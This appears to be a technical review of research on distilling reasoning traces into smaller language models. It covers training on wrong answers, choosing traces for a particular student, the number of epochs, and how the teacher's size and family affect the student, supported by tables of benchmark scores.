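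### Why wrong answers can teach

If checking answers makes so little difference, wrong answers must be reasonably good training material. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues tested this in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems, then trained the base model Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on 400 of its traces, using either only traces with correct final answers or only traces with wrong ones. Training on wrong traces gave scores of 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% for correct traces. Correct traces did slightly better on AIME 2025. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result with sets of only 50 solutions.

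In a larger version of the experiment, Yu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 3,000 problems from Qwen3-4B, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. On mathematics tests, students trained on the wrong traces gained 94.7% as much as those trained on the correct ones. A 4-billion-parameter student solved about 13% of the training problems at the start and 34.6% after training on wrong answers to them, so it hadn't simply learned the wrong answers. Training on correct answers raised its score to 36.4%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the student mainly learns how to organise a long solution, using knowledge it already has.

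Yet poor solutions can do real harm, as those in NuminaMath did to some students. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, help to explain the apparent conflict. Their teacher was the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and the student was the 2-billion-parameter version, which solved 12% of MATH500 before training. As well as ordinary correct and wrong solutions, they had the teacher write deliberately bad ones, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct ones:

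| Training solutions | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Teacher's, correct answers | 23% |
| Teacher's, wrong answers | 19% |
| Human-written | 17% |
| Teacher's, 25% deliberately bad | 18% |
| Teacher's, 50% deliberately bad | 14% |
| Teacher's, 75% deliberately bad | 12% |
| Teacher's, all deliberately bad | 8% |

All solutions in the second and last rows end in a wrong answer, but training on the ordinary wrong ones helped the student, while training on the deliberately bad ones left it worse than before. A strong teacher's failed attempt therefore differs from a low-quality solution, because it usually contains many sound steps and perhaps one mistake.

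A solution's final answer is a poor guide to whether its steps are sound. The researchers read ten of the teacher's solutions with wrong final answers and ten with correct ones. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of these four, the teacher had to count the ways of choosing four school courses, including English and at least one mathematics course. It reached the correct answer, nine, by counting the same three combinations three times.

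A correctness check also can't detect that a derivation started from the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares correct traces that a model wrote with and without seeing the answer. The student learned less from the traces written with the answer in view, though it scored no worse on multiple-choice tests. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) cites earlier work in which damaging a trace's structure, by shuffling or deleting steps, did more harm than wrong final answers. When Guha and colleagues cut self-correction such as "wait" out of 12,000 traces, the student's average on four tests fell from 51.4 to 26.3. The cuts also shortened the traces from about 11,600 tokens to 330, so they must have removed much of the working too.

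Correct answers still have some advantage over wrong ones. Chandra and colleagues tried to use both a correct and a wrong solution to each problem, which makes their comparison fairer than those in which wrong traces come mostly from hard problems and correct ones from easy problems. Training on correct solutions rather than wrong ones raised the score by 4 points on MATH500 and lowered it by 2 points on GSM8K. The difference was largest on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The same student scored 36% on Countdown after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones, probably because a single wrong operation ruins the result.

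Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that their wrong traces worked well as training data because they came from harder problems. If so, a developer who discards every wrong answer also loses many of the most useful training problems, which would help explain why OpenThoughts gained so little from checking answers.

### Choosing traces that suit the student

Several research groups have since tried to choose traces by how well they suit a particular student. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection*, do this while the teacher is still writing. The teacher produces up to 16 versions of the next 4,000 tokens, and the software keeps the one with the lowest perplexity for the student:

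$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here m is the number of tokens in the passage. The sum is the same as in the training loss, so a low perplexity means the student already assigns the text a fairly high probability. The teacher then continues from the chosen version, and only solutions with correct answers go into the training set.

With QwQ-32B as teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as student, this selection method raised the student's average on five mathematics tests from 15.5 to 34.9, compared with 29.0 for ordinary distillation. The teacher scored 73.9, so the student closed 33% of the gap to the teacher with selection and 23% without it. Selection helped only when the student was first trained on 3,000 of the teacher's traces. Without that training, the student reached 29.1, about the same as with ordinary distillation.

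Familiarity alone can't explain which training text works best. A student's own writing is the text most familiar to it, yet when He and colleagues trained the student on its own correct solutions, it averaged only 24.3. The best traces seem to contain something new in a form that the student can easily follow. Chandra and colleagues found further evidence for this when they had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma paraphrase human-written solutions without adding anything. A 9-billion-parameter student scored 37% on MATH500 after training on the paraphrases, compared with 30% for the original solutions and 34% for the teacher's own correct solutions.

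Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, start from the student's own attempts and have another model improve them. Their questions come from MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. An unchanged copy of the student reads each version, and the researchers keep the one that makes it most likely to give the right answer. They compared this with training on bare answers and on the student's unedited correct traces, then tested each result on MuSiQue and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar test with other questions:

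| Training of Qwen3-8B | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6% | 52.1% |
| Improved and selected traces | 58.4% | 68.6% |

Training on bare answers did almost as well as the full method on MuSiQue but made the student worse on the other test, so MuSiQue alone would hardly show the benefit of the traces. Some of the improvement may come from giving the final answer extra weight during training.

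## How many passes over the data: the effect of training epochs

Developers have to decide how many times the student should go through the training set. They usually hold some examples back and measure the student's loss on them during training. This validation loss falls at first, then rises when the student starts to overfit, meaning it picks up details peculiar to the training examples. The textbook advice is to stop training at that point.

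Developers of chat models were already ignoring this advice in 2022. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 for 16 epochs on answers written by people. Validation loss started to rise after the first epoch, but human raters still preferred the models trained for longer. Alpaca used three epochs. LIMA, published in 2023, trained a model for 15 epochs on only 1,000 carefully chosen answers. It found that loss on held-out text was a poor guide to the quality of the model's answers, so it compared the answers themselves to pick a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

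Validation loss can rise while answers improve because it depends only on the probability the student assigns to one particular answer. Suppose the student gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.8 and the token in the held-out answer a probability of 0.1. If training changes these to 0.98 and 0.01, the student will write much the same text as before, but the loss on the held-out token doubles from 2.3 to 4.6.

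For reasoning traces, developers have mostly used more epochs when they had fewer examples. The Gemini run used five epochs on 1,000 examples, and LIMO, a similar recipe from 2025, used 15. DeepSeek used two or three epochs on a much larger set for R1, and the developers of the open model Olmo 3 used two on more than 2 million examples. Kopiczko and colleagues, who list these numbers, point out that developers usually reported the number of epochs without testing alternatives.

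### Repetition against more examples

In pretraining, a common rule of thumb is that repeating text more than about four times adds little, as Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*. Kopiczko's team tested whether something similar holds for fine-tuning on reasoning traces. They gave every student the same number of weight updates. With one example per update, 51,200 updates allow one pass over 51,200 examples or 16 passes over 3,200.

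The students were the base models Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The examples came from the Olmo 3 project's training set and covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and conversation, with traces of up to 10,000 tokens. Each smaller set of examples was part of the next larger one, and each combination of epoch count and set size had its own training run, starting from the base model. The researchers chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, that worked best for a single pass over 51,200 examples, so any bias from this choice would favour the single pass.

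The table gives the average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. The figure in brackets is token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training answers that match the trained student's top prediction.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% (78.8%) | 18.9% (79.4%) | 16.2% (81.5%) |
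| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% (84.1%) | 25.4% (84.2%) | 21.8% (88.5%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% (100%) | 34.4% (100%) | 18.7% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

Sixteen passes over 3,200 examples gave every student more than twice the score of a single pass over 51,200. The gain was largest on GPQA, where Qwen3-8B scored 21.6% after the single pass and 51.0% after sixteen. Olmo3-7B did as well with 400 examples as with 3,200 when it was trained for enough epochs. The pattern was the same for traces with wrong final answers and for mathematics traces from teachers with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

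Scores stopped improving at about the point where the student had memorised its training answers. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest adding epochs until token accuracy approaches 100%, then stopping. Measuring token accuracy takes little compute and needs no test questions. Validation loss would have been a bad guide, because it kept rising while the scores improved.

The signal works less well for the smallest student. Qwen3-4B memorised faster and did best after eight epochs, when its token accuracy was 96.1%. Training it to 99.9% would have lowered its score by 3.4 points. The later falls in the table are also hard to interpret, because each row has half as many examples as the one above. Qwen3-8B may have got worse between 16 and 128 epochs because it repeated its examples too often, or because 400 examples were too few.

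Repetition did not make the student forget more of what it already knew. With the same number of updates, Olmo3-7B lost less accuracy on MMLU after many passes over 200 examples than after one pass over a larger set.

They do not establish why memorising a few hundred texts should help with new problems. One explanation they suggest is that the base model can already reason in this way, and that repetition makes it do so reliably. This fits the finding that a student can learn as much from wrong traces as from correct ones.

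### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the gain comes simply from the student finishing more of its attempts. A student that is still reasoning when it reaches the 30,000-token limit gives no answer and scores zero. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its attempts after one epoch and 89% after 32. No training trace was longer than 10,000 tokens, so the unfinished attempts were at least three times as long as any trace the student had trained on.

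Those two percentages come without the number of training examples, so they may belong to runs with different update budgets. Kopiczko and colleagues also give a breakdown for GPQA in which every run had 51,200 updates:

| Epochs | Examples | Attempts finished | Correct, of those finished | Correct, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
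| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

On the attempts it finished, the student was right about as often after one epoch as after 16. If the one-epoch student had finished 98.6% of its attempts and been right on 43.0% of those, it would have scored 42.4%, slightly more than the 16-epoch student. By this calculation, the whole improvement came from the student finishing more of its attempts.

That probably overrates the one-epoch student, because the attempts it finished were likely on easier questions. A more cautious estimate assumes it would only have guessed on the rest. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time and raise the score to about 31%. Finishing would then account for 17 of the 27 points gained, or about two thirds. The true share for GPQA is probably between two thirds and all of the gain.

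The overall scores in this breakdown are 2 to 8 points higher than those in the main results for the same settings, so these figures are approximate. There is no such breakdown for AIME, where guessing is useless. Unfinished attempts also affect the number of questions that students solved at least once in several attempts. On AIME 2024, Olmo3-7B solved 46.7% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts after one epoch, and 80.0% after 16 epochs. But if it finished only a quarter of its attempts after one epoch, it effectively had about four tries at each problem.

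Learning to finish its answers makes the student more useful. But it also means that the single-epoch scores understate what the student could already work out after one epoch, and that the table overstates how much reasoning the student learned from repetition.

### Students that get worse before they get better

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a student for eight epochs and saw the same problem appear and then fade. The student, Qwen3-14B-Base, learned from 20,480 mathematics problems with correct traces from Qwen3-32B. Each update used 256 examples, so one epoch took 80 updates. The scores are averages over three runs. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as a word limit.

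| Updates | Epochs | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 80 | 1 | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 2 | 55.3% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 320 | 4 | 61.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 640 | 8 | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

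After a quarter of an epoch of training on mathematics, the student had lost more than half its programming score and almost half its score for following instructions (IFEval). Its answers to GPQA questions had become 23 times as long. The programming score recovered by the end of the first epoch, but the IFEval score took about four epochs to recover and eventually rose slightly above its starting point. A developer who stopped after one epoch would have wrongly concluded that training on mathematics makes a model worse at following instructions.

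One of the paper's examples shows that the student learned to write long answers before it learned to use the extra length. After 40 updates, it tried to solve a geometry problem by deriving a fourth-degree equation that it couldn't solve. It recognised several times that it was stuck, but it never tried a simpler method and ran out of tokens. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, then solved it a second way, found that the two results disagreed, and corrected the error.

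Ren and colleagues found a similar dip with traces from DeepSeek-R1, with programming problems instead of mathematics, and with a student from IBM's Granite family. Google's Gemma 3 made large gains by the end, but its scores rose and fell during training.

### More examples still help

To separate repetition from the number of updates, Ren's team compared three schedules of 640 updates each:

| Examples | Examples per update | Epochs | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
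|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 256 | 8 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| About 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,480 | 32 | 1 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |

The last two schedules process the same amount of text, but eight passes over an eighth of the examples did better on all four tests, by almost 14 points on AIME. This supports the earlier result, this time with a larger student, a different training set and more examples per update.

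The number of updates seems to matter much less than the number of passes. In another run, the same student went through the 20,480 examples once in 80 large updates and scored 44.3% on AIME. Splitting the single pass into 640 smaller updates raised the score by less than 4 points.

With the same number of epochs, a larger training set still gave better results. Eight passes over 20,480 examples beat eight passes over 2,500 by 4.3 points on AIME and 5.5 on IFEval, although this took eight times as much computation. In Kopiczko's experiments, which trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on traces from Qwen3-8B, going from 400 examples to 1,600 raised its average from 26.1% to 35.5%. Repetition is therefore a good use of a limited computing budget or a small training set, but adding examples still helps when a developer has the data and computation to do both.

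It was also fairly hard to make this student overfit. Most developers gradually lower the learning rate over a run, so that the last updates are very small. With this schedule, Ren and colleagues doubled the training to 16 epochs, and the scores mostly held or kept improving. When they kept the learning rate constant for 16 epochs, some of the scores outside mathematics fell late in training. When they also doubled the rate, most scores fell, including those in mathematics, and the student's answers started to get longer again, which makes length a useful warning sign late in training as well as early.

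### Reasoning that later training can undo

All these scores come from models that have just finished supervised fine-tuning, but developers often train a reasoning model again afterwards, or release it to customers who do. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) tested how well the reasoning survives this further training.

The student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which could already solve 94.7% of the 221 MATH500 problems in the test. It trained on its own correct solutions to other problems, which taught it nothing new, so any later difference had to come from how Sheikh presented the solutions. Three versions of the student each trained for 140 updates of 32 examples. They then had one epoch of ordinary instruction tuning on 8,544 requests and answers written by people. In a separate, harsher test, they trained for 20 updates on similar data at three times the learning rate.

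| Training solutions | Before later training | After one ordinary epoch | After the harsher test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| Same problems, a new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |

The three versions were almost equal before the later training, which harmed only the version trained on repeated solutions. The student in the second row was trained on the same few problems just as often, but with different solutions, and it lost no performance. The damage therefore came from repeating solutions, not from having few problems. A training set with several answers to each question, like the final OpenThoughts set, would let a developer revisit problems in this safer way.

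The student still had the ability after the harsher test, since five updates on 160 new worked solutions restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. So did 20 updates on chat answers that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Before the repair, the student often gave up after a few lines or repeated itself in loops, even though Sheikh had started its reasoning. Someone who fine-tuned such a model without knowing about the repair would find only that it had become bad at mathematics.

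The student that fell from 95.4% to 86.0% had written the solutions itself, so its fall doesn't directly measure the risk of imitating a stronger teacher. Sheikh ran the harsher test again with traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The student trained repeatedly on the same traces fell from 95.0% to 33.7%, while one given a new trace each time it saw a problem stayed at 95.4%. Sheikh did not run the ordinary epoch on these students, but in a gentler stage of 60 updates, the student with repeated traces lost 6.9 points more than the other. Repetition increased the loss in every run, on three models. In the harsher test, the extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, depending on which problems the student had repeated.

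About three passes did no harm to the 9-billion-parameter student, but they damaged two other models in one of the harsh tests. The Gemini run's five passes fall between the numbers that Sheikh tested, and LIMO's 15 are well above them. The damaged student was far from having memorised its solutions, since its token accuracy on them was 90.7%, compared with 85.1% before training. A developer who trained until token accuracy approached 100% would probably go well past the point where the reasoning becomes fragile.

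Anyone who controls the later training can reduce the extra loss by mixing in a small share of the original solutions. When Sheikh made them 6.25% of each batch in the gentler stage, the extra loss fell from 13.1 points to 1.1. This doesn't help if customers do the later training without access to those solutions. All of Sheikh's training used LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, so full fine-tuning may give different results.

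Repetition did worse still when the student had to learn something new. Sheikh trained the same base model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, which it could almost never do beforehand. With the same number of updates, the student that repeated its examples reached 37.9%, while the one that saw each example once reached 66.3%. This is the opposite of what happened with Olmo and Qwen on contest problems. It supports the idea that repetition mainly brings out abilities the base model already has, although the evidence comes from only one artificial task.

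### Repetition before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is usually the next stage for a reasoning model, and it trains the same skill as SFT on the traces. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models for *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* and found that the best student after SFT is often not the best after reinforcement learning. On the same data, eight epochs of SFT gave higher scores than two before reinforcement learning, but clearly lower scores after it. For Mistral's 12-billion-parameter NeMo model, scores after SFT kept rising up to four epochs, while scores after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two epochs of SFT.

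In one MATH500 comparison with training on repeated data, a Llama student trained on more varied examples without repetition scored 5 points lower after SFT but about 6 points higher after reinforcement learning. Some of the students trained on repeated data also used a higher learning rate, so repetition may not explain the whole reversal.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs varied attempts at each problem. It builds on successful attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails in the same way. Repeating the data makes the student more certain of each token, which should make its attempts more alike.

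Validation loss after SFT can help predict how well a student will perform after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues ranked students by different measures after SFT and compared each ranking with the final results. For Llama students trained on different numbers of examples and epochs, the correlation was 0.75 for the score after SFT, 0.94 for a prediction based on validation loss, and 0.95 for the share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts. A rising validation loss may therefore be a bad sign if reinforcement learning will follow, even though it may be harmless if SFT is the last stage.

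For a student that will go on to reinforcement learning, two to four epochs looks like a better starting point than the 16 or more that Olmo3-7B needed to get close to its highest score. A single epoch looks like too few, because in most of the experiments two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

### Short answers

The case for many epochs is weaker when the teacher's answers are short. Most of Olmo's improvement on GPQA came from learning when to stop, and a student that writes only a paragraph should have little trouble with that, so it probably can't make the same gain. InstructGPT's raters did prefer models trained well past the lowest validation loss, but those models were old and learned from human-written answers.

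Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) remark in *Loop the Loopies!* that fine-tuning at the usual scale often begins to overfit between the second and fourth epochs. They mean SFT in general, not short chat answers in particular. The number of epochs can't be the whole explanation, because they also trained a model with 6 billion parameters for ten epochs, on 2 trillion tokens in total, and saw its MMLU score rise with no overfitting.

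They suggest that their large batches, of more than 1,000 long sequences each, kept the model from specialising too narrowly. The time between repeats may also matter. Zuo and colleagues found that a very small model, with 100 million parameters, had largely forgotten a text after 1 to 5 billion tokens of further pretraining, and that repeating text after a long enough gap lowered the loss about as fast as new text. Gao's model saw around 200 billion tokens between repeats of an example. A student trained on 400 traces of at most 10,000 tokens each sees at most 4 million tokens per epoch, so it sees each trace again long before it could forget it.

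The closest controlled evidence on ordinary answers comes from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), from the company Baseten. The study used data from four customers' tasks, in areas such as leasing and customer support. A model had drafted each training answer and revised it until it passed an automatic check. With 5,000 examples, every student's validation loss was lowest after about two epochs. On the harder tasks, it was 40 to 120% higher by the eighth. Yet an automatic judge's scores for the students' answers held steady or rose through all eight epochs. The judge applied the same criteria that had shaped the training answers, so it may have been less sensitive to other kinds of damage.

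IFEval scores did fall. In one case, a Qwen3-8B student trained on the customer-support task scored 0.78 before training, 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. The decline was steep when the training task depended heavily on instructions, and absent when it only involved extracting information. The learning rate may explain part of the decline. In a single comparison, the IFEval score after eight epochs was 0.15 with a constant rate and 0.39 with a gradually decreasing one. Ren's student improved on IFEval over eight epochs, but it started as a base model and trained on long reasoning traces, which leave more to learn than a narrow customer task does.

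Training on new examples also worked better than repeating old ones. When O'Neill and colleagues doubled the number of examples from 5,000 to 10,000 while keeping the total amount of training the same, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Even with 15,000 examples, two epochs usually gave the lowest loss. They recommend adding examples and staying near two epochs. Longer training seems to do little harm to a student that only ever does one fixed task, but two or three epochs is safer for a general assistant, which has to follow instructions that weren't in its training set.

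## Whether a stronger teacher makes a better student

When researchers train copies of the same student model, each on a different teacher's answers, the strongest teacher often doesn't produce the best student. Developers have usually picked the strongest teacher they could get, which seems reasonable because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and solves harder problems. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family, to write training answers for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and in 2024 most public sets of model-written answers came from closed models such as GPT-4.

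### Chat models

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared 20 teachers in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They had 19 open models answer the same 100,000 instructions, then trained five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters for two epochs on each set of answers. They also tried some of these teachers on a larger student, Llama 3.1 8B, and separately tested GPT-4 as a teacher.

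A GPT model then compared each student's answers with those of GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. The scores below are the percentage of comparisons the student won, averaged over two tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval figure is corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Each pair of columns shows a smaller and a larger teacher from the same family.

| Student | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
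|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.6 | 14.9 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.8 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 13.6 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6 | 25.2 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 22.3 | 30.3 |

The smaller Gemma was the better teacher for four of the six students, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama was better than the 405-billion one for five. Xu and colleagues call this the larger models' paradox, but many of the differences are too small to justify that name. When they trained one student on different random samples of 80,000 instructions, its average score varied between 12.5 and 13.4, and most of the gaps between the two Llama teachers are smaller than that. The safer conclusion is that a teacher almost six times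 as large was no better. In the Qwen2.5 family, the largest teacher beat the 7-billion-parameter one every time, by 8 points for the largest student.

The teacher's model family mattered more than its size. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma was a better teacher than the 405-billion-parameter Llama for every student, usually by a wide margin. Two students, including Gemma 2 2B with a score of 12.9, did best with answers from the finished chat version of the same model. This doesn't help a developer, who could simply use the chat version, but it suggests that some teachers' answers are easier for students to learn from.

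GPT-4 came last in a comparison of seven teachers for the same student, the 4-billion-parameter Minitron. The student averaged 5.7 when trained on GPT-4's answers, 8.6 with the next-worst teacher's and 16.2 with Qwen2.5 72B's. Xu's team suggest that GPT-4 wrote shorter answers and that the judges favour longer ones. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also came last on the measure that corrects for it, at 6.6% against 9.5% for the next-worst teacher. The open teachers were also newer and may write more in the style that judges like. The tests measure how much a judge likes an answer, so they don't show that GPT-4's student learned fewer facts or reasoned less well.

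### Small students and long solutions

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, examined whether the student's size was the cause. They trained ten students for two epochs on solutions to problems from the 7,500-problem MATH training set. Their first comparison was between long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and short solutions from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Their second was between ordinary solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher and those from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The scores are averages over MATH, GSM8K, AIME 2024 and two other sets of competition problems, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

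| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
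| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short solutions, while all five larger students did better with long ones. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. Only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, and both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large one.

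The result for long solutions is fairly solid for the 1.5-billion-parameter student. After training on them, it scored 10.7 points lower on MATH and 7.9 lower on GSM8K, which are both large tests. The result is weaker for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, because two AIME problems account for 1.3 points of its 3.1-point difference.

The evidence on teacher size is even more fragile. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the difference between the teachers is 0.8 points on the average, and a single AIME problem is worth 0.67. For the 0.5-billion-parameter student, five AMC problems account for 2.5 points of the 3.5-point difference.

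Li's team also compared a 27-billion-parameter Gemma with a 9-billion one, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama with an 8-billion one. Counting the first pair, there were 15 comparisons for students of up to 3 billion parameters. The smaller teacher produced the better student in ten of these, but by more than a point in only three. For students of 7 billion parameters or more, the larger teacher produced the better student in all 15 comparisons.

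Two epochs may also have been too few for long traces, since students tend to write long answers before they can make use of the length. Li and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter student. After training on long solutions, it wrote about 3,400 tokens per answer, compared with 580 after short ones, and could get stuck repeating the same thoughts without stopping. Small models may also lack the necessary knowledge, which Li and colleagues suspect because a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap.

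Small students can learn something from long traces, as He and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter student did. Li's team did not train the same small students on both kinds of solution for eight epochs or more, which would be needed to test whether longer training removes the gap.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) re-ran Li's code and added the missing baseline, each student's score before training. Their Japanese paper, *実用的観点から見た CoT蒸留における教師–生徒能力差の影響*, examines whether the gap in ability between teacher and student matters in practice. In many cases, training had lowered the student's score. Some of Li's comparisons therefore show which teacher lowered the score less, and a developer would not have used either of the resulting students.

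They also criticise the choice of training problems. Li's team kept only problems that both teachers had solved, so that each student trained on the same questions. This isolates the effect of how the answers are written, but it removes a strong teacher's main advantage, which is supplying correct answers to more and harder problems.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then designed a test closer to normal practice. They chose 15 BBH reasoning tasks on which the teachers scored more than 30 points higher than the students, and used every correct answer from each teacher as training data. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When they compared teacher sizes, this time 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, training helped consistently on 11 tasks. On 8 of these, the smallest students still did better with the smaller teacher, but its advantage shrank or reversed as students got larger. When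 they compared long and short solutions, the same pattern appeared on only 2 of 10 tasks.

The effect of teacher size therefore held on most tasks, while the effect of long solutions mostly didn't, the opposite of what one would expect from the mathematics scores. But these students also trained for only two epochs, so the question about longer training remains open.

The stronger teacher usually produced an equal or better student at every size on tasks where the teachers differed widely, such as sorting words alphabetically or closing a sequence of brackets. This happened mostly where one teacher supplied at least 1.3 times as many correct answers as the other.

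### Reasoning models as teachers

OpenThoughts reports the same problem with larger students and stronger teachers. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B on the paper's tests, but the 7-billion-parameter student did better when trained on QwQ's answers, by 1.9 points in programming and 2.6 in mathematics, so the researchers switched to QwQ for their final training set.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of reasoning teachers. Eleven teacher models each solved 5,000 mathematics problems three times, and five base models were trained on each resulting set of solutions for eight to ten epochs. The table gives four of the students' average scores across AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500, with teachers ordered by their own scores on the same tests.

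| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
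| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 69.5 | 17.9 | 48.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Nemotron-Super (49B) | 82.3 | 72.2 | 23.7 | 56.4 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
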